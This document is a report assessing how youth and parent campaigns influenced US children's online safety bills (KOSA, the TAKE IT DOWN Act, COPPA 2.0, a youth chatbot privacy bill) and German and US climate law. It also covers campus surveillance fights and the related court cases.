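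In June the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, agreed a new text with its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone. The House passed it on 29 June by 267 votes to 117. Leaders had used a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, and the text passed with 11 votes to spare. The package combines 14 measures, including rules for chatbots and online games, an age-verification requirement for pornography sites and a version of the children's privacy bill known as COPPA 2.0.

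The House version of KOSA differs from the Senate's in several ways. The table draws mainly on Bernard's *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (2026) and Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026).

| | Senate's KOSA | House's version in the KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Take reasonable care in creating and running design features, to prevent and reduce listed harms | Keep and enforce reasonable policies, practices and procedures that address listed harms |
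| Listed harms | Include eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety | Threats of violence, sexual exploitation and abuse, drugs and gambling, financial deception |
| When a company must treat a user as a minor | When the circumstances fairly imply that it knows | When it knows or should have known |
| State laws | States may pass and enforce their own | States may set stricter rules |

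The House text also explicitly states that its required policies do not create a duty of care. According to *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), negotiators made the change because they feared that a general duty would push platforms to censor lawful speech. A duty of care would also expose companies to many negligence lawsuits, according to The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*. Concerns about teenagers' access to information and companies' legal costs both led to the deletion, and the bill's wording cannot show which weighed more.

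The deletion was only a partial victory for the young opponents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still opposed the KIDS Act, saying that it could make all social media users prove their age. The bill's supporters replied that it contains no such rule for social media, and its KOSA section explicitly says that it does not impose one. But the bill makes companies responsible for users they "should have known" were minors, which gives them a reason to check everyone's age. Child safety groups had wanted that standard because, they said, a looser one would let platforms accept whatever age a child typed in. The stricter standard also makes anonymous browsing harder, as the ACLU had warned.

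The package would also require a parent to act before players under 17 could communicate with others in an online game. This is a modest safeguard for most families, but a real obstacle for a closeted 16-year-old whose friends are in the game and whose parents would disapprove of them.

Young supporters got much of what they wanted on settings. The House version would turn on the most restrictive settings for minors by default, let them opt out of personalised recommendations and make platforms pay for independent audits. But it dropped the duty on mental health harms without replacing it, and that duty was the part aimed most directly at the anxiety and compulsive use that Qureshi had described. Their allies in the House accepted the compromise, including Representative Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat whom Qureshi had named as a partner for getting the Senate's bill through the House. White's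 *US House passes the KIDS Act* reports that Castor contributed to the 2026 negotiations and called the result a "meaningful step".

### The Senate since June 2026

Blackburn and Blumenthal called the House bill "dead on arrival" while their own version was still waiting for a committee vote. On 12 May, at a rally in Washington, parents had chanted "Mark it up!" at Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. Cruz promised to bring up the bill but gave no date. The committee approved it on 5 August by a unanimous voice vote. By then, 76 senators supported the bill, including Blackburn.

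Despite that support, the bill did not get a floor vote. The majority leader, John Thune, had cosponsored the 2025 bill, but a full debate would use up days that the Senate needed for spending bills. Just before the autumn recess, Blumenthal again tried to avoid that debate by asking for unanimous consent. Paul objected, as he had in 2024. Charles (2026) reported the objection for the conservative site Townhall in *Rand Paul Blocks Bipartisan Senate Push to Fast-Track Federal Online Censorship Legislation*, a headline similar to the ACLU's criticism of the bill.

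When Congress left to campaign for the midterm elections, the House and Senate still disagreed. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported on 9 October that members on both sides regarded the duty of care as a red line. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, hoped to add a ban on social media for under-16s to any final package, a different policy from the one both youth campaigns had debated. The negotiators have until early January 2027, when this Congress ends and the bills lapse.

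### Whose influence is visible

House leaders had the most power over the outcome, and the evidence for their influence is the strongest. They decided in 2024 that KOSA would not reach the floor, and in 2026 that it would get there only without the duty of care. Paul had similar power in the Senate as long as Thune would not give the bill floor time, and neither he nor the House leaders needed a campaign's support to use their power.

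Bereaved parents left more evidence of their influence than any other outside group. An early version of the KIDS Act would have blocked state laws on the same subjects, perhaps including the design codes described above. The Record reported that parents played a pivotal role in the negotiations that removed this provision. Its interviewees included Molak, who had flown from Texas to Washington more than 20 times, and Josh Golin, who runs the child advocacy group Fairplay. Both are campaigners with reason to think the parents mattered. Blackburn credited parents with helping on the bill for several years, and Cruz thanked them in his opening remarks, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Politicians like to praise grieving families, so the evidence is modest, but it ties the parents to a particular change, which is enough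 to grade their influence as documented. The parents still could not get the duty of care through the House.

The technology industry was divided over KOSA. Snap and Pinterest endorsed it in 2024, and OpenAI did so in May 2026. NetChoice, the trade association suing over the state codes, disliked both bills but called the House text "a real effort to improve" on the Senate's. An industry source told Roll Call that companies were more familiar with the House's standard. The House text was therefore closer to what KOSA's industry opponents wanted. Before the vote, Blumenthal spoke of the need to stop the White House from forming an alliance with large technology companies, but neither his warning nor the industry opponents' preference for the House text is evidence that lobbying produced it.

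Young campaigners are much harder to find in the record of 2026. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) and CT Mirror both describe the August committee meeting, where parents held up pictures of their dead children and one senator proposed that they stand and say the children's names. Neither account names a youth campaigner, and nor do Cruz's remarks. Young people appear in them mostly as victims, or as users whom adults want to protect. Someone from a youth group may well have attended the meeting or spoken to senators' staff beforehand, but the senators thanked the parents.

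This report therefore grades the young campaigners' effect on KOSA as claimed on both sides. Young supporters made repeated visits and were among the allies the sponsors chose. Young opponents argued that the bill would lead to censorship. That argument changed the Senate's text and helped remove the duty from the House's, but Paul, NetChoice and the ACLU's own lawyers were making it too. The split also complicates any claim to speak for young people as a whole, since senators could find teenagers who supported either vote.

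## What have young people won on privacy and deepfakes?

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the federal law most clearly linked to particular teenagers. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, eleven months after senators introduced it. Two broader bills on young people's privacy, COPPA 2.0 and the Youth AI Privacy Act, have also met little resistance in the Senate, but neither has become law.

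### How two teenagers became witnesses

On 2 October 2023, 14-year-old Elliston Berry of Aledo, Texas, woke to frantic texts from a friend. A fellow student had used AI to turn ordinary photos of Berry and two friends into fake nudes, and had sent them to other students from Snapchat accounts. Within a day, fake nudes of nine girls were going around the school, according to The Texas Tribune's *A Texas teen was the victim of fake AI nudes* (2025). The school identified the student within a week but did not tell the girls' families who it was, because the student was a minor.

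Berry's mother, Anna McAdams, started contacting politicians that December. Senator Ted Cruz's office replied in April 2024 and later flew McAdams to Washington to discuss a possible bill. The Snapchat accounts stayed up until Cruz had his staff call the company, months after the families had first tried to reach it. Berry was unsure about speaking in public, but she told her mother, "Mom, I can do this," after the June 2024 news conference that launched the bill.

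Dorota Mani also stood with Cruz at the launch, according to Senator Cruz's office's *e-Newsletter*. Her daughter Francesca, a high school student in New Jersey, had been a victim too. Berry later testified at a Senate hearing in Dallas, and both teenagers spoke at a Capitol Hill roundtable with the First Lady, Melania Trump, in March 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee's *House Leaders Pledge to Advance ‘Take It Down’ Act* reports that Melania Trump urged Congress to pass the bill, Speaker Mike Johnson called himself "a full supporter", and the majority leader, Steve Scalise, promised to bring it to the floor quickly. The Senate had already passed it unanimously in February, and the House passed it at the end of April with two votes against.

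Berry's influence on the bill is documented. Cruz told The Texas Tribune that "Elliston was the impetus for this bill", and his office was talking to her mother before there was a bill, which supports his account. The 48-hour rule also closely matches the family's complaint about Snapchat. But Cruz had an obvious reason to credit her, and his remark does not show that Berry shaped any clause.

Adults led this campaign. McAdams approached the politicians, senators settled the text, and the First Lady and Cruz gave it a public platform. On Hart's ladder, Berry's part is closest to "assigned but informed", since adults ran the project but she understood it and chose to join. Both teenagers also wanted things that the Act does not provide. Mani told the roundtable that schools must impose real consequences for deepfake abuse, and Berry and McAdams went on to campaign for lessons about AI in high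 schools.

Congress might have passed a similar law without the young campaigners. By the committee's count, nearly every state already had a law against publishing intimate images without consent, and 30 of those laws explicitly covered sexual deepfakes. Victims had also been able to sue under federal law since 2022. Other victims and their relatives spoke at the roundtable, and Encode was among the bill's supporters.

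### What the Act does

The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image without the subject's consent, or to threaten to. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. A computer-generated image counts only if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic one. Consent to being photographed does not count as consent to publication. People who pass an image on in good faith, for example to the police, are exempt.

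The Act's other main part applies to platforms, which had a year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026 they have had to offer a way to request removal, and to take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces this part and can seek up to $53,088 per violation.

The bill's two House opponents, Republicans Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison, argued that it could lead to censorship. Advocacy groups objected that 48 hours may be too short to check a request properly and that platforms will remove lawful images as a result. Cruz replied that people can say what they like but "don't have a right to harm the rights of others."

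Cruz's reply is a better defense of the criminal offense than of the removal deadline. When a removal request is false or mistaken, the image may harm nobody. A moderator often cannot tell from a picture whether the person shown agreed to publish it, and deleting it is easier than finding out. KOSA's opponents worried about the same incentive. But the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires a platform to judge one reported image at a time, while KOSA's duty of care could affect everything a platform recommends.

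### Enforcement in 2026

In the week before the removal duty took effect, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X, to remind them of it. The agency also opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026). According to the FTC, it then warned 12 "nudify" services, which turn a clothed picture into a fake nude, that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. In late September the agency was still explaining the complaints process in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026). These early steps do not show whether a girl in Berry's position can now get a picture removed within two days.

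Prosecutors have moved faster. James Strahler of Ohio became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026. He had used AI images to harass several women and had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He received a 15-year sentence in September. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) lists his other offences as cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. Given the Act's maximum sentences, those offences probably account for most of the 15 years.

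The news site Court Watch reviewed the early cases in July and found three successful prosecutions, each of a man who had targeted several women, according to Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026). Court Watch doubted that the law would work as well against isolated abuse by ex-boyfriends, colleagues or classmates. The culprit in Berry's case was a classmate and a minor, so the removal duty would probably have helped her more than the threat of prosecution.

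The TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal provisions have some protection from constitutional challenge because they are narrow. In August 2026 a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protects the private possession of AI-made child abuse images if no real child appears in them, Cole reported. The Act's criminal provisions cover only publishing images or threatening to, and the rules on fakes apply to images of identifiable people.

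### COPPA 2.0

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) restricts how companies collect and use data from children under 13. The Washington Times (2026) reported that COPPA 2.0 would extend the restrictions to teenagers aged 13 to 16 unless they consent to the collection themselves. The bill would also ban targeted advertising to children and teenagers, limit the data that companies gather and create an "Eraser Button" for deleting that data, according to Senator Cassidy's office in *Cassidy Legislation to Protect Children and Teens Online Passes Senate* (2026). These changes would affect how companies handle data on every young user they know about, so they are broader than a duty to remove one kind of image.

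Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the original 1998 law as a House member, leads COPPA 2.0 with Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 5 March 2026. An earlier version also passed the Senate but failed in the House, according to Engadget's *COPPA 2.0 passes the Senate again, unanimously this time*.

This time the House passed Representatives Tim Walberg and Laurel Lee's version, but as one of the 14 measures in the KIDS Act. The passage of COPPA 2.0 therefore depends on the argument over the duty of care in KOSA, which is in the same package. Senators Maria Cantwell and Richard Blumenthal also objected that the package could affect state privacy laws and current lawsuits against technology companies, White reported. Both chambers have now approved a version of COPPA 2.0 in the same Congress, but they still have to agree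 on one text.

### The Youth AI Privacy Act

Senator Markey introduced the *Youth AI Privacy Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 25 March 2026 to regulate chatbots that people under 18 use. As introduced, the bill would apply when a company knows that a user is a minor or when the circumstances fairly imply it. At the start of each session and at least every 30 minutes after that, chatbots would have to tell minors that they are not talking to a human. The FTC would have to write rules against push notifications, unprompted messages, rewards for frequent use, and typing bubbles that imitate a person.

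The bill would also limit how chatbots use minors' personal data. As introduced, it would have let a company use that data to shape replies only if it had collected the data recently and in the same session. The aim is to stop a product from using months of private disclosures to keep a teenager talking. Other clauses would ban companies from advertising to minors through chatbots and, except for safety work, from using minors' data to train AI models.

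The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version of the bill by voice vote on 5 August. The committee removed individuals' right to sue, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that supported the bill. Without that right, families would depend on public officials to enforce the law. But Markey fended off an amendment that would have removed a 30-day cap on how long a chatbot can remember what a minor tells it, Broadband Breakfast reported.

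The Young People's Alliance supported the bill in a joint letter with 14 other organisations, including Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the parents' group ParentsSOS. The letter, published by EPIC (2026), is dated the day before the vote. Signing it does not link the Alliance to any clause or any senator's vote, so the group's influence is at most claimed rather than demonstrated.

At the same meeting, the committee also approved a rival bill, Cruz's CHATBOT Act, which would require family accounts through which parents could oversee a child's use. A teenager would need a parent's consent to open an account. Markey's bill mostly restricts the company. The difference matters to teenagers who want to keep something from their parents, a concern that also arose in the debate over KOSA.

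### Campaigns on campus

Students have also fought surveillance by their own universities, where administrators can decide without a vote in a legislature. In February 2020 the University of California, Los Angeles dropped a proposal to use facial recognition with its security cameras, after students objected and Fight for the Future campaigned against it. When the pandemic moved exams online, students opposed software that watches test-takers through their webcams. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign announced in early 2021 that it would stop using one such product, Proctorio, after students petitioned against it. The university cited problems for people with disabilities.

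Both were changes in university policy, not statutes. Each applied to one campus, and a later administration could reverse it. Aaron Ogletree, a student at Cleveland State University, sued instead. In 2022 a federal judge held that the university had violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, by making him show his bedroom to a webcam before a test. That ruling is not a statute either, but it is harder to undo than a policy because it rests on the Constitution. As a district court decision, it does not bind other courts.

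### Why one bill passed

The TAKE IT DOWN Act might have succeeded because it had identifiable victims, a narrow remedy, sponsors from both parties or little opposition from industry. The table compares it with COPPA 2.0 and KOSA.

| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | COPPA 2.0 | KOSA (Senate version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm | Identifiable people, some of whom testified | Young users in general | Young users in general, with bereaved parents as advocates |
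| Remedy | A crime, and removal of reported images | Limits on data and advertising | A duty of care, and protective settings |
| Companies that endorsed it | Meta, Google, TikTok, Snap | Google | Snap, Pinterest, OpenAI |
| Senate sponsors | 6 Republicans, 6 Democrats, 1 independent at introduction | 7 Republicans, 14 Democrats, 1 independent | 76 senators from both parties |
| Outcome | Law in May 2025 | Each chamber has passed its own version | The House removed the duty of care |

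Cross-party sponsorship cannot explain the difference, because all three bills had it. Identifiable victims were not enough either, since KOSA had bereaved parents, whose stories were at least as painful as Berry's, and still lost its duty of care in the House. Such victims may still have been necessary, though apparently not in the Senate, which passed COPPA 2.0 without a comparable figure.

Industry's role is harder to judge. Google endorsed both COPPA 2.0 and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but only the second became law, so the backing of one large company does not guarantee passage. IAPP's *Markey outlines where US Senate stands with children's online safety* quotes a Google official who said the company already prohibited personalised advertising to minors, so that part of COPPA 2.0 would cost it little. Four of the largest platforms endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, possibly because its remedy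 is narrow and removing images that nobody defends costs less than changing how a product makes money.

The bill's narrow remedy is the explanation that best fits the outcomes, although a single success is weak evidence. The narrow remedy gave legislators less to bargain over, and the bill could advance on its own, as Vermont's design code did on the second attempt. COPPA 2.0, by contrast, went through the House in the same package as KOSA.

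But a narrow remedy did not guarantee a vote. The Senate first passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in December 2024, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later without a House vote. In 2025 the bill had the same purpose, lead sponsor and young witness, but Melania Trump had taken it up, Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House, and the House had months to act instead of weeks. Johnson, who had held back KOSA over free speech, supported this bill even though opponents raised free speech objections to it too. The record is not enough to separate the effects of the First Lady's support, the extra time, and hearing Berry and Mani at the roundtable where House leaders made their pledges.

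## What did the youth climate movement change in law?

The best measurement of a youth-led campaign's effect comes from Germany, where economists estimated how much the 2019 school strikes changed the way people voted. The Green Party gained more in counties where more people had joined the strikes. But the clearest change in German climate law came through the courts. In April 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld part of a complaint by young claimants, and parliament tightened the country's climate targets before the summer recess. In the United States, the Sunrise Movement helped put a large climate programme on the Democrats' agenda. Congress passed a much-altered version in 2022 and repealed much of it in 2025.

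### Measuring the strikes

Fridays for Future grew out of a weekly protest that Greta Thunberg, a Swedish schoolgirl, began outside Sweden's parliament in 2018. At its peak in 2019, up to 1.4 million people joined its protests in Germany, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Youth climate movement drives public debate about policy*. Most strikers were too young to vote, so Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024) asked whether the adults around them voted differently, in *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting* (Nature Human Behaviour, March 2025 issue).

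Nobody had counted how many people from each county took part, so the researchers estimated the numbers. They listed 3,906 protests in 2019 from the records of local authorities, the movement's website and social media. They bought data on journeys between counties, based on the phones of one mobile network's customers, and worked out the normal traffic between each pair of counties on days without protests. When more people than usual travelled to a county that was holding a protest, the researchers counted the surplus as protesters. They tested the method on football matches, where it predicted the number of travelling away fans well.

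They then compared each county's Green vote with its own vote at the previous election of the same type, which economists call a first-difference model. In words, the equation is:

change in Green share = β × protest participation + average change in that state at that election + changes in the county's population and economy + error

Comparing each county with itself keeps places that have always leaned Green from distorting the result. The data cover 960 county-election pairs between 2019 and 2021. The estimate of β is 0.76, meaning that the Greens gained an extra 0.76 percentage points in a county where participation was one standard deviation higher. Their average share at the previous elections was 15.4 per cent, so the gain is about 5 per cent of that share. The accepted manuscript prints 0.5 per cent, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.

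Fabel and colleagues found that counties that later had large strikes had not swung towards the Greens more than others in earlier elections, including those after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, when environmental worries also rose. This makes it less likely that places already turning Green simply produced more strikers.

The researchers also used rainfall on 15 March 2019, the day of the first global strike. Rain kept some students at home, and those who missed that strike were probably less involved afterwards. The rain was unrelated to anyone's politics, so if counties where it rained then swung less to the Greens, smaller strikes are the likely reason, provided that the rain affected votes only by reducing the number of protesters. Nobody can test that condition directly, but the researchers did allow for each county's usual rainfall on that date.

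With rain as the instrument, the estimate fell to 0.43 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.007 to 0.85) in a model that accounts for neighbouring counties having similar weather and politics. The standard method, two-stage least squares, does not account for this and gave 2.34 points (−0.15 to 4.83), an interval that includes zero. The researchers expected the standard method to overstate the effect. Still, the rain evidence depends heavily on how the model treats neighbouring counties, and it supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

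The ifo Institute's 2022 press release *Climate Protests Helped the Greens in Germany's 2019–2021 Elections*, based on an earlier version of the study, attributed 0.45 points of the party's 6.3-point gain, or about 7 per cent, to the protests. In it, Maria Waldinger, one of the researchers, said the team could speak "definitively". The journal version is more careful and mostly uses the word "relationship".

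These figures come from comparing counties in the same state, so they miss any effect the strikes had on the whole country at once, for example through national television. Over 2019, the share of Germans who named the environment among the country's most pressing problems rose from around 10 per cent to almost 60 per cent. The strikes and the previous summer's drought probably both contributed to that rise, but nobody has separated their effects.

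### Parents, politicians and newspapers

Fabel and colleagues also examined how strikers too young to vote could affect an election, using a daily telephone poll that asked 76,563 people how they had voted last time and how they would vote now. Among people living with children under 18, a one-standard-deviation increase in protest was associated with a 0.46-point rise in the share who planned to switch to the Greens. People without children at home showed no significant change. The whole effect came from respondents aged 31 to 55, the group most likely to have school-age children. Most of the switchers had voted for one of Germany's two big parties, the centre-right CDU/CSU or the centre-left SPD.

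The poll did not record the children's ages or whether they had been on strike. But another result suggests that young people were persuading adults at home. Green votes rose with the number of people who had left the county to protest, and neighbours would not have seen those protests.

Green members of parliament were 18 per cent more likely to post about climate on Twitter when protest in their constituency was a standard deviation higher, but members of the CDU/CSU and the SPD showed no significant change. Local newspapers printed about 9 per cent more articles on climate, some of them reports of the protests. They also ran more climate articles over the whole of 2019 where the strikes were larger.

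The effect on votes therefore earns the grade of measured, which none of the American campaigns described so far has reached. But this does not show an effect on legislation. The Greens were in opposition in the federal parliament until December 2021. The CDU/CSU and the SPD, whose members' posts did not change, governed together and wrote the climate laws of 2019 and 2021. Losing parents' votes may well have frightened those parties into acting, but Fabel and colleagues did not test that.

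They also warned against applying the result outside Germany. Germany's proportional voting system lets smaller parties grow, and the Greens had local branches in many cities. An American student who persuaded a parent to vote Green would usually not have affected the election result.

### The 2019 act and the court

Germany's first national climate law, the Federal Climate Change Act, took effect in December 2019. It required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, and set yearly limits for sectors such as transport and buildings.

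No clause of Germany's 2019 climate act traces to the climate strikers, and their effect on it has not been shown. The governing parties had promised a climate law in their coalition agreement of early 2018, before Thunberg's first protest, and the 55 per cent target dated from the government's 2010 energy plan. The timing does suggest that the strikes mattered, since the cabinet agreed its climate package on 20 September 2019, the day of the largest strike, but Fridays for Future rejected the package as far too weak. Clean Energy Wire credits the movement with a "crucial role" in pushing parties to commit to limiting warming to 1.5°C, which is plausible as a judgment about the public debate.

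Four constitutional complaints took a different route, the first in 2018 with claimants including BUND, a large environmental association. Nine young people brought another, backed by the environmental groups Germanwatch, Greenpeace and Protect the Planet, according to Germanwatch's *Historic win for climate constitutional complaint* (2021). One of the nine was Luisa Neubauer, a student and the best-known member of Fridays for Future in Germany. Another group, Deutsche Umwelthilfe, shared a law firm with other young activists, according to the firm's letter to the federal president, *Ausfertigung der Novelle des Bundes-Klimaschutzgesetzes* (Deutsche Umwelthilfe, 2024).

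Adults supplied the lawyers and much of the organising, so these cases were not purely youth-led. But the two environmental associations among the claimants could not have won on their own, because the court held that they, unlike individuals, had no right to bring a constitutional complaint. The winning argument also suited young claimants particularly well.

*Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the German Federal Constitutional Court's summary of its order, explains the court's reasoning. The constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, which the judges read as a duty to reach climate neutrality, meaning no net emissions. Because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, Germany can emit only a limited amount more. The act would have let the country use up most of that amount by 2030. Emissions would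 then have had to fall very fast, and because nearly everything people do still causes emissions, the state would have had to restrict almost every kind of freedom. Those restrictions would have fallen on people who were young in 2021. Legislators therefore had to spread the burden fairly over time, and a single instruction to the government to set further limits in 2025 was not enough.

The judges left legislators a good deal of discretion and rejected the claimants' argument that the 55 per cent target was too low to protect their lives and health. The court ordered only that parliament set out by the end of 2022 how emissions would fall after 2030.

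Germany's parliament did much more than that, eighteen months early. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany passes new Climate Action Law, pulls forward climate neutrality target* reports that the amended act moved the climate neutrality target from 2050 to 2045, raised the 2030 emissions reduction target from 55 to 65 per cent, and added a target of 88 per cent for 2040.

The link between the claimants and the targets for the years after 2030 is documented and as strong as any in the record, because those targets followed from a court order the claimants won. Their link to the higher 2030 target is weaker. The judges had declined to strike down the old target, the European Union had just raised its own target for 2030, and a federal election was due in September. Neubauer said the ruling gave the movement what it needed for the campaign, and the 2019 strikes had already made climate an issue on which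 the governing parties were losing votes. The lawsuit and the strikes probably reinforced each other in bringing about the higher 2030 target.

### The 2024 amendment

The Greens entered government in December 2021 with the SPD and the Free Democrats, a pro-market party. Their coalition weakened the act. The Bundestag, the lower house, passed the change on 26 April 2024, and it took effect that July.

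Under the original act, a ministry whose sector exceeded its yearly emissions limit had to produce an immediate programme to get back on course, so a particular minister was answerable for emissions from cars or from boilers. The amendment kept the headline targets but replaced the yearly sector limits with a total for the whole economy, so lower emissions in one sector can make up for an excess in another.

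The economic case for this is that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever sector emits it, so a country may as well cut where cutting is cheapest. The objection is that transport and buildings take decades to change, and without a yearly check ministers can put off the hard decisions. Stefanie Langkamp of the campaign network Climate Alliance accused the government of "postponing climate protection to the distant future", in Clean Energy Wire's *German parliament approves climate law reform lambasted by NGOs*. Verfassungsblog's legal commentary *Not a Disaster, but a Missed Opportunity* (2024) was milder.

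The measured gain in votes for the Greens did not guarantee the laws that climate groups wanted. Some parents had switched to the party because of their striking children, but it then helped to pass the amendment, which climate groups fought. Neubauer and the other claimants from 2021 went back to the court with Greenpeace, Germanwatch and more than 50,000 other people, according to a summary published by Germanwatch.

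### Sunrise and the Green New Deal

People in their twenties founded the Sunrise Movement in 2017. On 13 November 2018, a week after Democrats won the House of Representatives, about 200 of its members occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, who was about to become Speaker. Police arrested 51 of them. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a newly elected representative from New York, joined the protest. Sunrise wanted a House committee with the power to draft a Green New Deal, a programme of public spending to end emissions and create jobs.

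Pelosi had already proposed a climate committee before the sit-in. The one she set up in 2019 could hold hearings but could not write bills or issue subpoenas, so Sunrise did not get what it had asked for, though it did get attention. In February 2019 Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey, who later led COPPA 2.0, introduced a Green New Deal resolution. It stated aims and would have had no legal force even if passed. When Republican leaders forced a Senate vote that March, nobody voted for it, 57 senators voted against, and 43 Democrats and allies voted "present" to protest the forced vote.

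Sunrise gained a more useful position in 2020, when its co-founder Varshini Prakash joined a climate policy group. The group was one of several that Joe Biden formed with Bernie Sanders, his defeated rival for the Democratic nomination. It recommended carbon-free electricity by 2035, and Biden adopted that date in July. Prakash's seat is documented evidence of Sunrise's influence on the drafting of the party's platform.

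The Inflation Reduction Act, which Biden signed on 16 August 2022, was the largest climate law in American history. It offered about $370 billion, mostly in tax credits for things like wind farms, batteries, electric cars and heat pumps. People disagree about how much credit Sunrise deserves for it.

Sunrise's admirers point out that the Democrats' previous attempt, the cap-and-trade bill that failed in 2010, tried to make pollution expensive. The 2022 act paid for clean energy and promised jobs, an approach Sunrise had popularised. They argue that the sit-in made climate a priority for a party that had avoided it for years, and that Democrats might otherwise have used their one-vote Senate majority for something else.

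Sceptics of the movement's influence point to the origins of the bill's text. Congress had subsidised wind power through the tax code since 1992. In 2017, before the sit-in, Ron Wyden, the Oregon senator who later held up KOSA, proposed tax credits open to any clean technology. Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat who had opposed the Green New Deal resolution, held the deciding vote. In 2021 he forced Democrats to drop a plan to reward utilities for switching to clean power, the part of the package closest to the 2035 goal. Manchin and Chuck Schumer negotiated the final bill in private, and it tied new offshore wind leases to continued oil and gas leasing. Sunrise had protested against Manchin for more than a year, with no visible effect.

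Both accounts can be right, since one is about how climate reached the top of the agenda and the other is about the bill's wording and the final vote. The first is hard to check because the party's interest in climate was also growing for other reasons, including wildfires, cheaper solar panels and Jay Inslee's presidential campaign on the issue. This report therefore grades Sunrise's effect on the act as "claimed". Sunrise's leaders were lukewarm about the bill but supported it as better than nothing.

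### Young plaintiffs in other courts

American climate plaintiffs have done best in Montana. Its constitution guarantees "a clean and healthful environment", yet a state law stopped officials from considering greenhouse gas emissions when they reviewed projects such as coal mines. Sixteen young people sued in 2020 in *Held v. Montana*, with lawyers from the adult-run group Our Children's Trust. A judge ruled for them after a trial in August 2023, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the ruling by six votes to one in December 2024.

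The decision lets officials consider emissions but does not require them to refuse a permit, and Montana's legislators amended the review law again in 2025. A much more ambitious case, *Juliana v. United States*, asked federal judges to order a national plan for phasing out fossil fuels. The Ninth Circuit held in 2020 that courts had no power to do that, and the Supreme Court declined to revive the case in March 2025. The judges in Germany and Montana relied on constitutional provisions about the environment, which the United States Constitution lacks.

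Being young is not enough to win a climate case. On 9 April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint by six young Portuguese people, who had not first gone to their own country's courts. The same day, it ruled for an association of older Swiss women who had first gone to court in Switzerland.

### What survived a change of government

Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2024. The tax and spending act that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 ended the tax credits for electric cars that September and the credits for home solar panels and heat pumps at the end of the year. Wind and solar developers had to start building within a year or finish by the end of 2027 to qualify. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy, batteries and carbon capture survived with new restrictions.

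In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the 2022 act's energy credits, but almost all of them voted for the repeal in July. Supporters of the act had expected its money to protect it, because much of the new factory investment went to Republican districts. The technologies that kept their credits were mostly ones Republicans already liked, which suggests that cross-party support mattered more than local spending.

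The two American acts also had the same weakness. Democrats passed their act without any Republican votes, through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Republicans used the same procedure to undo it. The vice-president broke a tie both times.

Germany's 2045 target has lasted longer, through two changes of government, although pressure on it is growing. In July 2026 parts of industry, the unions and the CDU called for loosening it, according to ntv's *Industrievertreter und CDU-Vereinigung rütteln am Klimaziel 2045* (2026). That September Chancellor Friedrich Merz's cabinet of the CDU/CSU and SPD nonetheless reaffirmed the target in a plan for phasing out oil, coal and gas, as Wettengel (2026) reported in *Germany presents fossil fuel transition plan, reaffirms 2045 climate target*.

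One reason is that the CDU/CSU and the SPD, the parties now in power, passed the target themselves. Another is the 2021 ruling, in which the judges wrote that a strategy that gave up on climate neutrality would be plainly unsuitable for protecting people. A parliament that scrapped the goal would therefore expect to lose in court. It is unsettled how far the ruling also prevents smaller retreats. A paper by the Bundestag's research service has a section on whether legislators may weaken protection (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2026).

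The measures meant to reach the target have proved much easier to remove. The Merz government has dropped the rule that new heating systems must run on 65 per cent renewable energy, according to a 2026 report on German environmental law from Avosetta, a network of legal scholars. It has also agreed to auction 9 gigawatts of new gas-fired power plants by 2031. Climate Action Tracker, a group that rates countries' policies, judges that the government is weakening climate policy in nearly every area and that the targets are moving further out of reach. The target cuts no emissions without measures to meet it, but campaigners can sue over it, and missing it could cost Germany tens of billions of euros under EU rules.

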